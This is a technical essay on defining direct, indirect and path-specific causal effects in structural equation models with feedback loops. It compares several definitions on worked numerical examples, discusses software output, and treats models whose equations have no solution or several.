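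With negative feedback, the indirect effect can be zero under one definition and nonzero under another. Suppose the effect of anxiety on insomnia is −0.5. A unit of workload directly raises insomnia by 0.2, but it also raises anxiety by 0.4, which lowers insomnia by 0.2. Insomnia does not change, so the total effect on anxiety is 0.4 and the mediator-held indirect effect is zero. The treatment-edge definition splits the same 0.4 into a direct effect of 0.286 and an indirect effect of 0.114. The single-path effects are still 0.4 and 0.16, which add up to more than the total, so the part that belongs to neither path is −0.16.

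### Which walks each definition counts

In a linear model, the total effect is a sum over walks when that sum converges. The walks are grouped differently under the three definitions. The walks from workload to anxiety fall into four groups.

| Walks | Contribution | Mediator-held | Treatment-edge | Single-path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X → Y | 0.400 | direct | direct | direct |
| X → M → Y | 0.160 | indirect | indirect | indirect |
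| X → Y, then round the loop at least once | 0.267 | indirect | direct | neither |
| X → M → Y, then round the loop at least once | 0.107 | indirect | indirect | neither |

The mediator-held definition sorts walks by their last arrow into Y. Only the walk X → Y ends with an arrow from X, and the others end with M → Y. The treatment-edge definition sorts walks by their first arrow out of X. The single-path definition keeps only walks that don't repeat a variable.

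The mediator-held and treatment-edge definitions differ only in how they classify the walks that leave workload along the direct arrow and end by going from insomnia to anxiety. These walks contribute 0.267. They exist only because of the arrow from anxiety to insomnia, since without it a walk that takes the direct arrow to anxiety cannot continue to insomnia.

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, derive an identity for linear models that amounts to the mediator-held split. They separate the walks from X to Y that avoid M from those that visit it, and cut each walk that visits M at its last visit. The pieces before the cut add up to the total effect of X on M. The pieces after the cut never return to M, so they add up to the effect of M on Y when an experimenter sets M. In the running example, this gives 0.933 = 0.4 + 0.667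 × 0.8. In a larger model, the split depends on whether a walk ever visits M, and checking only the last arrow is a shortcut for three variables.

Hyttinen and colleagues also show that the identity holds whenever the equations have exactly one solution in every experiment that sets some of the variables, even if the sum over walks does not converge. In the earlier variant with a loop gain of −1.2, the sum diverges, but the equations still give a change in insomnia of −0.182. The identity then gives 0.4 − 0.182 × 0.8 = 0.255, which is the total effect found before by solving the equations.

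### Deleting an arrow

One way to test a definition is to delete the first arrow of a path and see whether the effect along that path goes to zero. Without the arrow from workload to insomnia, the equations are M = 0.5Y and Y = 0.4X + 0.8M. One unit of workload then raises anxiety by 0.667 and insomnia by 0.333.

The mediator-held indirect effect is now 0.8 × 0.333 = 0.267, although the path X → M → Y no longer exists. The treatment-edge indirect effect is zero because workload has no arrow to insomnia, so the whole effect of 0.667 is direct. The single-path indirect effect is also zero, but the single-path direct effect is 0.4, which leaves 0.267 that belongs to no path.

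The mediator-held indirect effect therefore fails as a measure of what travels along X → M → Y, but it does measure how much of the effect depends on M changing. Extra work makes people anxious, anxiety keeps them awake, and lying awake makes them more anxious. Keeping sleep constant would reduce the rise in anxiety from 0.667 to 0.4. "The effect through insomnia" can mean the effect that goes directly from workload to insomnia and then to anxiety, or the part of the effect that depends on insomnia changing. In a model with three variables and no loop, these are the same.

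Deleting the arrow from workload to anxiety instead reduces the total effect to 0.267. The mediator-held and treatment-edge definitions both count all of it as indirect, while the single-path definition counts 0.16. The first two definitions therefore differ only in how they classify influence that enters the loop at the outcome.

### Pearl's general definition

Besides the natural effects, Pearl gives a general definition of a path-specific effect (Definition 8 in the same paper), which Avin and colleagues follow. The analyst keeps some arrows active, freezes the others at their reference values, and takes the total effect in the modified model. Pearl illustrates the definition with an acyclic model in which the treatment affects Z and W, Z affects W, and both Z and W affect the outcome. To isolate the path from the treatment through Z and W to the outcome, the analyst freezes the treatment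 in the equation for W and freezes Z in the equation for the outcome.

Isolating the path X → M → Y in the running example requires keeping X → M and M → Y active and freezing X → Y, but the result depends on whether the return arrow, Y → M, is also frozen. If it is frozen, insomnia is 0.2 and anxiety is 0.16, the single-path number. If it is active, the equations are M = 0.2X + 0.5Y and Y = 0.8M, and anxiety is 0.267, the treatment-edge number. The direct effect depends on the same choice. It is 0.4 with only X → Y active and 0.667 with both arrows of the loop active as well.

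Pearl requires the active arrows to contain "the paths selected for effect analysis". The return arrow is not on any path from workload to anxiety, since such a path would have to visit anxiety twice, and this is a reason to freeze it. But that also means it is not on a rival path, and freezing it stops insomnia from responding to anxiety at all, which is a larger change to the system than switching off workload's direct influence. Definition 8 gives no rule for weighing these considerations. The problem cannot arise in an acyclic model, because no arrow out of the outcome leads back to it.

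Choosing which of the model's four arrows are active gives 16 combinations but only seven different effects: 0, 0.16, 0.267, 0.4, 0.56, 0.667 and 0.933. The mediator-held indirect effect of 0.533 is not one of them. To get 0.533, insomnia has to respond to a level of anxiety that includes workload's direct influence, while the outcome, which is also anxiety, has to exclude that influence. Anxiety would need two values at once, but it has only one in the modified model. Pearl describes direct and indirect effects as special cases of path-specific effects. With a loop, this is no longer true of the natural indirect effect, which Definition 8 gives only by subtraction, as 0.933 − 0.4.

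### Gong and Zhu's path intervention

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, propose a different definition, which they say also works for cyclic graphs. They treat each arrow as a channel that carries a value from a cause to its effect, and they keep two versions of each variable. The factual version follows the original equations. The counterfactual version follows the same equations with a fresh draw of the noise and with different inputs:

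- The arrow that leaves the treatment along the chosen path carries the new treatment value.
- Later arrows on the path carry counterfactual values.
- All arrows off the path carry factual values.

For the path X → M → Y, workload has a factual value of 0 and a new value of 1, and the factual averages of insomnia and anxiety are both 0. Counterfactual insomnia receives 1 from workload and the factual value from anxiety, so its average is 0.2. Counterfactual anxiety receives 0 from workload and an average of 0.2 from insomnia, so its average is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The same procedure for the path X → Y gives 0.4. These are the single-path numbers, because the return arrow from anxiety to insomnia carries only factual values, so the change never goes round the loop.

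The claim about cyclic graphs holds in one respect. If the path repeats no variable, the counterfactual versions do not form a loop among themselves, so they have unique values whenever the factual ones do. But Gong and Zhu do not pursue the cyclic case, citing "numerous complications", and their proof that one can estimate the effects from data assumes that the modified model is acyclic.

In a loop, the counterfactual distribution can differ from the factual one even when the intervention leaves the treatment unchanged. Suppose the new treatment value is 0, the same as the factual one, and the two noise terms are independent with a variance of 1. In an acyclic model, counterfactual anxiety would then have the same distribution as factual anxiety. Here factual anxiety has a variance of 4.56 and counterfactual anxiety has a variance of 2.37. The variances differ because, in the factual loop,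 whatever disturbs a person's sleep also raises the anxiety that feeds back into insomnia, and a fresh draw of the noise breaks this link.

The averages still agree because the model is linear, so 0.16 is correct as an average. In a nonlinear loop, even the averages could differ, and then an intervention that does nothing would appear to have an effect. Using the same noise for both versions would avoid this, but the result would be Pearl's Definition 8 with the return arrow frozen. It would also lose the method's main advantage, which is that fresh noise makes the effects identifiable in acyclic models even with a recanting witness.

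### Effects between two variables in the loop

So far the treatment has been outside the loop. Researchers also want to know how one variable in a loop affects another, such as how insomnia affects anxiety. Intervening on insomnia breaks the loop, and a one-unit increase in insomnia then raises anxiety by 0.8.

The usual matrix formula gives 1.333. *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models* (2011) states it as (I − B)⁻¹B, which equals (I − B)⁻¹ − I. It adds up all walks with at least one arrow, including walks from insomnia to anxiety that go back to insomnia and out again. An intervention on insomnia would cut these off. The formula in *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) gives the effect of an intervention. It drops the equation of the variable that the intervention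 sets and solves the remaining equations for the others. Here only the equation for anxiety remains, which gives 0.8.

The matrix formula's figure of 1.333 is the effect on anxiety of a steady push of one unit on insomnia. Suppose that someone moves to a noisy street, which adds a constant 1 to the equation for insomnia. The equations become M = 1 + 0.5Y and Y = 0.8M, so insomnia rises by 1.667 and anxiety by 1.333. Insomnia rises by more than one unit because the loop amplifies the push. Anxiety rises by 1.333/1.667 = 0.8 units for each unit of insomnia, as before. A single bad night does not change the equilibrium, because its effects die out in a stable system.

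Researchers usually interpret a total effect as an equilibrium multiplier, meaning the change in the outcome per unit of change in the cause once the system has settled. This is correct for workload and anxiety but not for insomnia and anxiety, where the multiplier is 0.8 and the formula gives 1.333. This objection was in the literature by 1990, along with a proposed remedy, which was to define the effect of one variable on another while holding a stated set of variables constant, so that total and direct effects become special cases. A more basic part of the objection is that a variable has effects in this sense only if something could change it. Even the multiplier of 0.8 is meaningful only if there is some way to set insomnia, such as medication.

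The experimental effects that Hyttinen and colleagues use fit this remedy. An experimental effect is the effect of one variable on another in an experiment that sets a stated list of variables. It is the total effect if the experiment sets only the cause, and the direct effect if it sets every variable except the outcome. In the running example, the total and direct effects of insomnia on anxiety are both 0.8, because the arrow between them is the only path from insomnia to anxiety that does not return to insomnia.

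Even specialists can confuse the two quantities. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) defines the total effect by an experiment that sets only the cause, but later gives the matrix of total effects as (I − B)⁻¹. For insomnia and anxiety, the definition gives 0.8 and the matrix gives 1.333. Dividing each column of the matrix by its diagonal entry would remove the discrepancy.

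The matrix convention is still in use. *Identification and Inference of Bi-directional Causal Effects in Mendelian Randomization* (2026) models two traits that affect each other, using genetic variants as outside influences on them. Its total-effect matrix sums the direct and indirect effects that spread through the feedback. This is reasonable because a genetic variant shifts a trait without fixing its value, as the noisy street does to insomnia. It would be a mistake to read an entry of such a matrix as the result of setting one trait.

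### What standard software prints

The widely used statistics packages SAS and Stata report direct, indirect and total effects for models with loops. According to SAS's *Total, Direct, and Indirect Effects*, the direct effects are the coefficients, the total effects come from the matrix formula, and the indirect effects are the total minus the direct. For the running example, this gives the following output.

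| Effect | Direct | Indirect | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload on anxiety | 0.400 | 0.533 | 0.933 |
| Insomnia on anxiety | 0.800 | 0.533 | 1.333 |

The row for workload is the mediator-held split, and its total is the effect of an intervention. The row for insomnia looks just the same, but its total is not the effect of an intervention on insomnia. (That 0.533 appears twice is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.)

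Stata's *Example 7 — Nonrecursive structural model* shows this with data that Duncan, Haller and Portes published in 1968 on 329 boys and each boy's best friend. In the model, the occupational aspirations of the respondent and his friend affect each other. The coefficient from the friend's aspiration to the respondent's is 0.2773, which is the effect of intervening on the friend's aspiration. The total effect in the output is 0.2947. The output also includes an effect of each boy's aspiration on itself, 0.0624, which is the sum of all trips round the loop.

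The same output illustrates the deletion test. In the model, the respondent's intelligence has an arrow to the respondent's own aspiration but none to the friend's. Stata still reports that intelligence has an indirect effect of 0.0178 on the respondent's aspiration, as well as a direct effect of 0.2855. All of the indirect effect is influence that first reached the respondent's aspiration along the direct arrow, then passed to the friend's aspiration and back. Under the treatment-edge definition, the entire total effect of 0.3033 would be direct.

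The choice of definition makes little difference in this example because the loop gain is only 0.059. The data also do not establish that there is a loop, since the coefficient from the respondent's aspiration to the friend's is 0.212 with a standard error of 0.156.

SAS and Stata treat unstable models differently. SAS does not compute total and indirect effects if the largest eigenvalue of the coefficient matrix is above 1 in absolute value. The manual entry for Stata's *estat teffects* advises caution in interpreting indirect effects when there is feedback, and warns that the command can still return a finite number for an unstable model. The SAS rule would suppress the misleading total effect of −2.8 in the earlier variant with a loop gain of 1.2, but it would also suppress the 0.255 in the variant with a gain of −1.2, where the system can still settle.

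### Which question each definition suits

Pearl mentions a firm deciding whether to hide a decision from a competitor, and equates the firm's question with asking for the natural direct effect of the decision. Suppose the decision is a price cut, the outcome is the firm's sales and the mediator is the competitor's price. If the competitor could learn of the cut only from an announcement, hiding it would keep the competitor's price at its reference value. But a competitor who also watches the firm's sales will respond to a secret price cut once sales rise. The treatment-edge direct effect predicts the firm's sales when the competitor responds this way. The mediator-held direct effect predicts them when something other than secrecy, such as a long contract, keeps the competitor's price fixed.

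The same distinction matters to an employer who wants to limit the anxiety caused by a higher workload. The employer could offer treatment that keeps each employee's insomnia at its level before the workload rose. Anxiety would then rise by 0.4 instead of 0.933, so the treatment would prevent 0.533. Alternatively, the employer could schedule the extra work so that it doesn't cut into sleep. This removes only workload's direct influence on insomnia, and anxiety would still disrupt sleep. Anxiety would rise by 0.667, so the new schedule would prevent 0.267. An employer who used the indirect effect of 0.533 from standard software to predict the benefit of the new schedule would expect twice the actual benefit.

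The best case for the mediator-held definition is that it measures how much of the effect depends on the mediator, whatever made the mediator change, which is what matters to someone who can control the mediator. It also accounts for all of the total effect, and in a linear model an experiment that sets the mediator can estimate the direct part.

Some economists make a similar choice for systems that develop over time. *Transmission channels, dynamic mediation, and higher-order impulse responses* (2025) considers an oil-price shock, after which consumer prices and the central bank's interest rate affect each other and industrial production. Natural effects have the recanting-witness problem here. The paper instead measures a mediator's contribution by comparing outcomes under two specified paths of the mediator over time, with the treatment fixed. This makes sense for the interest rate because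 a central bank can choose its path.

The treatment-edge definition suits decisions about the treatment itself, such as changing a drug so that it no longer causes a side effect. Pearl observes that removing the headaches a drug causes is not the same as setting headaches to zero, because patients also get headaches for other reasons. In a loop, one of those reasons may be the disease the drug is meant to treat, and the treatment-edge definition leaves that influence in place. It also passes the deletion test and accounts for all of the total effect. However, it requires that we can conceive of changing the treatment along only one arrow, perhaps by splitting the treatment into components. It is also a poor measure of the mediator's importance. In the deletion test, it gave an indirect effect of zero, although holding insomnia constant would have prevented 40% of the rise in anxiety.

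The case for the single-path definition is strongest when feedback has not had time to act, or cannot act. In the earlier round-by-round calculation, anxiety was 0.56 after two rounds, which is the sum of the two single-path effects. If influence never completes a trip round the loop, an extreme case of what *Finite Feedback Cycling in Structural Equation Models* describes, then 0.56 is the whole effect. That anxiety equals this sum at some round depends on the paths in the example being short. If insomnia affected anxiety only through fatigue, influence along X → M → fatigue → Y would take three rounds to arrive. If anxiety still acted directly on insomnia, a trip round the loop would also take three rounds, so influence that had gone straight from X to anxiety would complete its first trip in the fourth round. That is one round after the longer path had delivered its share, and a still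 longer path could arrive after the feedback had begun.

At equilibrium, the single-path definition leaves part of the effect unassigned. For a treatment outside a loop of two variables, the unassigned share of the total effect equals the loop gain. This share is 40% for workload and anxiety, but only about 6% for intelligence and aspiration in the Stata example.

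## When the equations have no solution or several

In the running example, each system of equations had exactly one solution, and the definitions differed only in how they divided the effect. Other models with loops have no solution, or several, and then the effect itself may be undefined or ambiguous.

Bongers and colleagues give two simple examples, both with a loop gain of exactly 1. If x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁, any common value satisfies both equations, so the model is compatible with any probability distribution over common values. If x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁, substitution gives x₁ = x₁ + 1, which has no solution. Nonlinear loops can also have a few separate solutions. Another of their examples uses the equation x = x − x² + αU², which simplifies to x² = αU². For nonzero noise U, this has two solutions if α is positive and none if α is negative.

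### Interventions that remove a solution

A model may have exactly one solution until someone intervenes on it. Bongers and colleagues show this with a five-variable model, of which three equations matter here:

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + x₄ + U₁

x₃ = −x₄ + U₂

x₄ = x₂ + U₂

Let x₁ be a treatment that an experimenter sets. The second equation gives x₃ + x₄ = U₂, so x₂ = x₁ + U₁ + U₂. Now suppose the experimenter also sets x₃ to 1, which removes the second equation. Putting x₄ = x₂ + U₂ into the first equation then gives

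x₂ = x₂ + x₁ + 1 + U₁ + U₂.

The x₂ terms cancel, so no value of x₂ solves the equations unless the remaining terms sum to zero. If the experimenter also sets x₄ to 1, the equations again have a solution, x₂ = x₁ + 2 + U₁.

This is because x₂ lies on two loops. The loop x₂ → x₄ → x₂ has a gain of 1, and the loop x₂ → x₄ → x₃ → x₂ has a gain of −1, so the gains cancel. Setting x₃ cuts only the second loop, and the first loop's gain of 1 then rules out a solution. Setting x₄ cuts both loops.

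This matters for mediation. With x₃ as the mediator and x₂ as the outcome, the total effect of x₁ is exactly 1, but the controlled direct effect has no value at any level of x₃. (Fixing the value on a single arrow can also remove a solution.)

### A motor with two solutions

Many electric motors have a start button and a holding contact. The motor runs while someone holds the button down or while the contact is closed, and the running motor keeps the contact closed. Let X be 1 if the button is down, M be 1 if the contact is closed and Y be 1 if the motor runs. The equations are

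M = Y

Y = 1 if M = 1 or X = 1, and otherwise Y = 0.

With the button down, the only solution is M = Y = 1. With the button up, the second equation becomes Y = M, and there are two solutions, one with the motor off and the contact open, the other with the motor running and the contact closed. Both occur in practice. A motor that someone has started keeps running after they let go of the button.

Each of Pearl's effects depends on which solution we use for X = 0.

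| | Motor off when X = 0 | Motor running when X = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y(0) and M(0) | 0 | 1 |
| Total effect, Y(1) − Y(0) | 1 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0) | 1 | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0) | 1 | 0 |

In the first column, the direct and indirect effects add up to 2, while the total effect is 1. The mismatch comes from the interaction between the button and the contact, either of which is enough to run the motor, rather than from the loop. If we measure the indirect effect with the button down, as Steen and Vansteelandt do, it is 0 in both columns.

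The controlled direct effects are unambiguous because fixing the contact breaks the loop. Pressing the button starts the motor if the contact is held open, an effect of 1, and makes no difference if the contact is held closed, an effect of 0. The natural direct effect is ambiguous only because the equations do not determine the contact's reference value.

### Two worlds with the same noise

A counterfactual compares two worlds for the same individual. The twin model represents them with two copies of every variable. Both copies follow the model's equations and share the same noise, but an experimenter can intervene on one copy alone. In an acyclic model, the noise and the interventions determine every value, so sharing the noise is enough to determine how the two worlds are related.

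In the motor example, the two copies of the model can disagree even though they share the same noise. Suppose the button is up in both copies. Each copy has two solutions, so the twin model has four, and in two of these the motor runs in one copy but not in the other. We could then conclude that the motor is off but would have been running if nothing had been different. The equations give no reason to prefer a matching pair of solutions, so Bongers and colleagues define a counterfactual distribution only relative to a chosen pair, one for each world.

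### The composition property

Splitting a total effect into a direct and an indirect part relies on a property called composition. If we set a variable to the value it would have had anyway, nothing else should change. For a mediator, this means

Y(x) = Y(x, M(x)).

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out where the property enters. Composition allows us to rewrite the total effect Y(1) − Y(0) as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). We then subtract and add Y(1, M(0)):

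Total = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))].

The first bracket is the indirect effect with the treatment held on, and the second is the direct effect. The second step is only arithmetic, so the identity depends on composition.

In the motor example, the composition rule Y(0, M(0)) = Y(0) fails if M(0) and Y(0) come from different solutions. Holding the contact at M(0) with the button up gives Y(0, M(0)) = M(0), which may differ from Y(0).

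| M(0) | Y(0) | Total | Direct | Indirect | Direct + indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the two middle rows, the parts no longer add up to the total. We could make them add up by defining the direct effect as Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0), as Pearl does. But in the third row this would compare a motor with a closed contact to one with an open contact, so it would no longer be the effect of the button alone. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, accordingly treat composition as an assumption needed to call the two parts direct and indirect. They also require the treatment to come before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome, an order that a loop at equilibrium doesn't have.

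Always taking M(0) and Y(0) from the same solution avoids the problem for the motor but not in general, because holding a mediator at its own reference value can create new solutions. In the model with x₁ to x₄, setting x₁ to 0 gives exactly one solution, in which the mediator x₃ equals −U₁ − U₂. If we hold x₃ at that value, the equations for x₂ and x₄ reduce to x₂ = x₂, which every number satisfies. So Y(0, M(0)) has infinitely many values even though Y(0) has only one. If we also raise x₁ to 1, the equations reduce to x₂ = x₂ + 1, so Y(1, M(0)) does not exist. The natural direct effect is therefore undefined, although the model has exactly one solution at each level of the treatment.

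A weaker form of composition still holds. If some solution under do(X = x) has M = m and Y = y, then some solution under do(X = x) and do(M = m) together also has Y = y. This is because values that satisfy all the equations still satisfy the ones that remain after we drop the equation for M. Full composition fails because several outcomes are possible, and a loop is one way this can happen. According to *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023), the full property also fails in models without loops if the laws allow several outcomes for the same causes, and the weaker form holds there too.

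### Requiring every solution to agree

One response is to count a counterfactual as true only if it holds in every solution. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, defines truth this way for models with any number of solutions, and also defines a weaker notion that requires the counterfactual to hold in at least one solution. Halpern interprets several solutions as several equilibria, such as those of rabbit and wolf populations, so a model with more than one solution need not be wrong.

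With the motor's button up, it is then false that the motor would be running and false that it would be off, but true that it would be one or the other. Likewise, we can say only that the total effect is either 0 or 1. Some useful claims do hold in every solution, such as the claim that holding the button down never stops the motor.

This approach also avoids a contradiction. Models with unique solutions satisfy a rule called reversibility. If setting M to m makes Y equal to y, and setting Y to y makes M equal to m, then M and Y have those values without any intervention. Applied to the motor with its button up, the rule implies that the motor is running, because closing the contact starts the motor and starting the motor closes the contact. It also implies that the motor is off, because opening the contact stops the motor and stopping the motor opens the contact. Halpern's general version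 implies only that each pair of values occurs in some solution, which is correct.

In Halpern's approach, every counterfactual is trivially true if the equations have no solution. In the model with x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁, for example, it would be true both that x₁ is 5 and that x₁ is 6. Halpern's language can rule this out by adding the condition that at least one solution exists, and definitions of effects that use this approach should include that condition.

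Halpern also states that composition, read as a claim about all solutions, holds in every model. The example with x₁ to x₄ shows that it does not, since x₂ has a single value before we hold x₃ at its own value and can take any value afterwards. Halpern's models usually allow only finitely many values, but the example also works without noise if each variable is 0 or 1 and addition is modulo 2. This failure does not affect Halpern's complete set of axioms for the general case, because those axioms use the weaker form of composition.

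Requiring all solutions to give the same value is the most cautious response, but it leaves many effects undefined. If the solutions give different values for some individuals, those individuals have no effect to include in a population average. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) keeps the same definition but concentrates on models with unique solutions, where the requirement makes no difference.

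### Reporting a set of effects

An analyst can report every value that some solution supports instead of declining to give a number. For a single motor, the total effect is then the set {0, 1}, which is not very informative, but a set can be more useful for a population.

Suppose that 30% of the motors in a factory have a working holding contact. In the other 70%, the contact still closes when the motor runs but no current flows through it, so the motor runs only while the button is down. The total effect of the button is either 0 or 1 for motors with a working contact and 1 for the rest. The average total effect is therefore between 0.7 and 1, as is the average natural direct effect. The average natural indirect effect, with the button up, is between 0 and 0.3.

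Giving a separate range for each effect hides how the effects vary together. If q is the share of all motors that run with the button up, the total and direct effects are both 1 − q and the indirect effect is 0.3 − q. A total effect of 1 with an indirect effect of 0 is therefore impossible, although each number is within its own range. Reporting the formulas with q from 0 to 0.3 would be better. Someone could also measure q by counting the motors that run with nobody at the button. That would determine the average effects for that factory on that day, but after a power cut q would be 0, even though the equations would be the same.

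A set of possible effects is less helpful when the solutions form a continuum. If x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁, the difference between two worlds can be any real number. The analyst also has to decide which pairs of solutions to allow. If all pairs are allowed, the possible effects of changing nothing on a single motor are −1, 0 and 1. If there is no solution, the set is empty.

### Giving each solution a probability

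*Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, by Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, gives a rule that produces a single probability distribution whenever the equations have a solution for at least some possible noise values. The rule cuts the loop and then keeps only the consistent cases. For the motor, we guess whether the contact is open or closed, with equal probability. We use this guess in the motor's equation to compute Y, then compute M from Y, and keep the run only if M matches the guess. With the button up, we keep runs with either guess, so each solution gets a probability of 1/2. With the button down, we keep only the runs where we guessed "closed".

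Ferradini and colleagues borrow the idea from quantum teleportation and prove that the result does not depend on where we cut the loop. The resulting probability of a set of values is the probability that the noise makes those values a solution, divided by the average number of solutions.

They leave interventions to future work, but we can apply the rule separately for each button position. The average of Y is then 1 with the button down and 0.5 with it up, so the total effect for a single motor is 0.5. The natural direct and indirect effects are also 0.5 each.

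Under this rule, noise values with more solutions gain weight and those with none drop out. In the factory, motors with working contacts have two solutions when the button is up, so they count twice, and their share rises from 30% to 0.6/1.3 = 46%. With the button down, they have one solution each and their share is 30%. The share of motors running with the button up is 0.3/1.3 = 0.231, which gives an average total effect of 0.769. But this effect is a comparison between two different mixtures of motors. If we kept the share with working contacts at 30% and gave each of a motor's solutions an equal chance, the effect would be 0.85.

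An example in the paper shows that the rule can even link independent causes. Two independent coin flips, x₃ and x₄, are inputs to a loop between two binary variables, x₁ and x₂. The equation for x₁ makes it differ from x₂ exactly when x₃ = 1, and the equation for x₂ makes it differ from x₁ exactly when x₄ = 1. The equations have two solutions if the coins agree and none if they do not, so under the rule the coins always agree. Ferradini and colleagues compare this to selecting cases by a common effect of the coins. That may be appropriate for the closed causal loops in spacetime that partly motivate their work. In a trial, however, one coin might be the random assignment of treatment, and the rule would then undo the randomization.

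Applying the rule to the twin model does not solve the pairing problem either. With the button up in both copies, each of the four pairs of solutions gets a probability of 1/4, so a motor's state would differ between the copies half of the time even though nothing has changed. The rule also covers only variables with finitely many values, because a random guess for a continuous variable almost never matches exactly.

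### Choosing a solution

The remaining option is to choose one solution by a stated rule. *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) assumes such a rule for each group of variables that influence one another, and requires it to be stable across the interventions under study. Each effect then has a single value, but that value depends on the chosen rule as well as on the treatment.

A field may have its own reason for a particular rule. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) applies causal models to networks of arguments that attack one another. Under one standard way of evaluating such networks, it selects the solution that accepts the smallest set of arguments, which suits a cautious reasoner. The analogous rule for the motor would choose "off" whenever the button is up, which is wrong when the motor is already running.

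*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) suggests a way to match solutions between worlds. It studies acyclic models in which the same causes can have several outcomes, and carries the outcomes that actually occurred over to the counterfactual world. Extended to loops, this rule would give a loop the same solution in both worlds if its inputs are the same in both. A motor that is off with its button up would then stay off in a world where nothing changes, which removes the mismatched pairs. But if the button is actually down, there is no actual solution for X = 0 to carry over, so the rule does not determine whether the motor would be running with the button up. That depends on how the button came to be up. The motor keeps running if someone releases the button, but is off if nobody ever pressed it.

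A selection rule helps only when the equations have at least one solution. In the model with x₁ to x₄, a rule could pick the original value of x₂ from the infinitely many that Y(0, M(0)) allows, which would restore composition at baseline. It could not supply a value for Y(1, M(0)), because the equations then have no solution. Simple models, in which every subset of equations is uniquely solvable, exclude both problems.

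## How holding one arrow fixed can destroy the equilibrium

A simple model has exactly one solution under every node intervention. This is enough for total effects and for the mediator-held definition, which require setting only whole variables. Other path-specific effects need edge interventions, which this guarantee does not cover, and a simple model can have no solution when a single arrow is held fixed.

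### A model that survives every node intervention

Let P, Q and R influence one another, and let a treatment X act on P. With the noise omitted, the equations are

P = Q + X

Q = 0.5P + R

R = 0.5Q − 0.25P

P, Q and R are all zero when X = 0. When X = 1, the solution is P = 2, Q = 1 and R = 0, which satisfies each equation: 2 = 1 + 1, 1 = 0.5 × 2 + 0 and 0 = 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2. The total effect of X on Q is therefore 1.

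Bongers and colleagues give a test for whether a linear model has a unique solution. As before, B is the matrix of coefficients, and here the rows of I − B are (1, −1, 0), (−0.5, 1, −1) and (0.25, −0.5, 1). We delete the rows and columns of the variables that the experimenter sets. The remaining equations have exactly one solution, whatever their inputs, if and only if the determinant of the remaining block, called a principal minor of I − B, is not zero.

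| Variables the experimenter sets | Variables left to the equations | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | P, Q, R | 0.25 |
| P | Q, R | 0.5 |
| Q | P, R | 1 |
| R | P, Q | 0.5 |
| any two | the remaining one | 1 |

No determinant is zero, so the model is simple. Its equilibrium is also stable if the variables adjust gradually and at the same rate, because the eigenvalues of B are about −1.11, 0.27 and 0.84, all with real parts below 1. (If the variables jumped to their new values in rounds, the eigenvalue of −1.11 would make them overshoot by more each time.)

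### Holding the arrow from P to R

Suppose we want the effect of X on Q that avoids the arrow from P to R. Under Pearl's general definition, that arrow carries the reference value of P, which is 0, and everything else responds to X = 1:

P = Q + 1

Q = 0.5P + R

R = 0.5Q − 0.25 × 0 = 0.5Q

Putting the equations for P and R into the equation for Q gives

Q = 0.5(Q + 1) + 0.5Q = Q + 0.5.

Subtracting Q from both sides leaves 0 = 0.5, so no value of Q satisfies the equations and the effect is undefined. Adding noise does not remove the contradiction, because the noise cancels when we compare each individual with their own reference values.

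At baseline, by contrast, X = 0 and the arrow is still held at 0, so the equations reduce to Q = Q, which every number satisfies. The system had one solution before the arrow was held and now has infinitely many, even though the arrow is held at the value it already carried.

The ordinary mediation results don't show this problem. R is 0 with or without the treatment, so under the mediator-held definition, the effect of X on Q through R is zero and the direct effect is 1. An analyst could reasonably conclude that R plays no part in the effect and that an arrow into R is safe to ignore.

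The trouble comes from the way the loops overlap. The model has three, and all of them pass through Q:

| Loop | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| P → Q → P | 0.5 |
| Q → R → Q | 0.5 |
| P → R → Q → P | −0.25 |

When every pair of loops shares a variable, the determinant is 1 minus the sum of the gains, here 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A node intervention removes all arrows into a variable. Setting R removes the arrows into R from P and Q, which breaks the negative loop and one of the positive loops, leaving a gain of 0.5. Setting P breaks the negative loop and the other positive loop. Setting Q breaks every loop, so no node intervention can break only the negative one.

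Holding the arrow from P to R does that, since it is in no other loop. The two positive loops remain, and their gains add up to 1, so the determinant is zero. Each of the other four arrows inside the system belongs to a positive loop, and holding any one of them leaves a determinant of 0.5 or 0.75.

Real coefficients would never give gains that add up to exactly 1, except by coincidence, but a sum close to 1 is almost as bad. A slight change to the coefficient of Q in the equation for R shows this.

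| Coefficient of Q in the equation for R | Total effect of X on Q | Effect of X on Q that avoids P → R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.49 | 0.96 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | −50 |

An analyst who knew this coefficient to within 0.01 could estimate the total effect well but could not determine even the sign of the path-specific effect.

### A relay on the arrow

An edge intervention can be rewritten as a node intervention if we add a variable to the model. Put a relay W on the arrow from P to R, so that W copies P and R listens to W:

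W = P

R = 0.5Q − 0.25W

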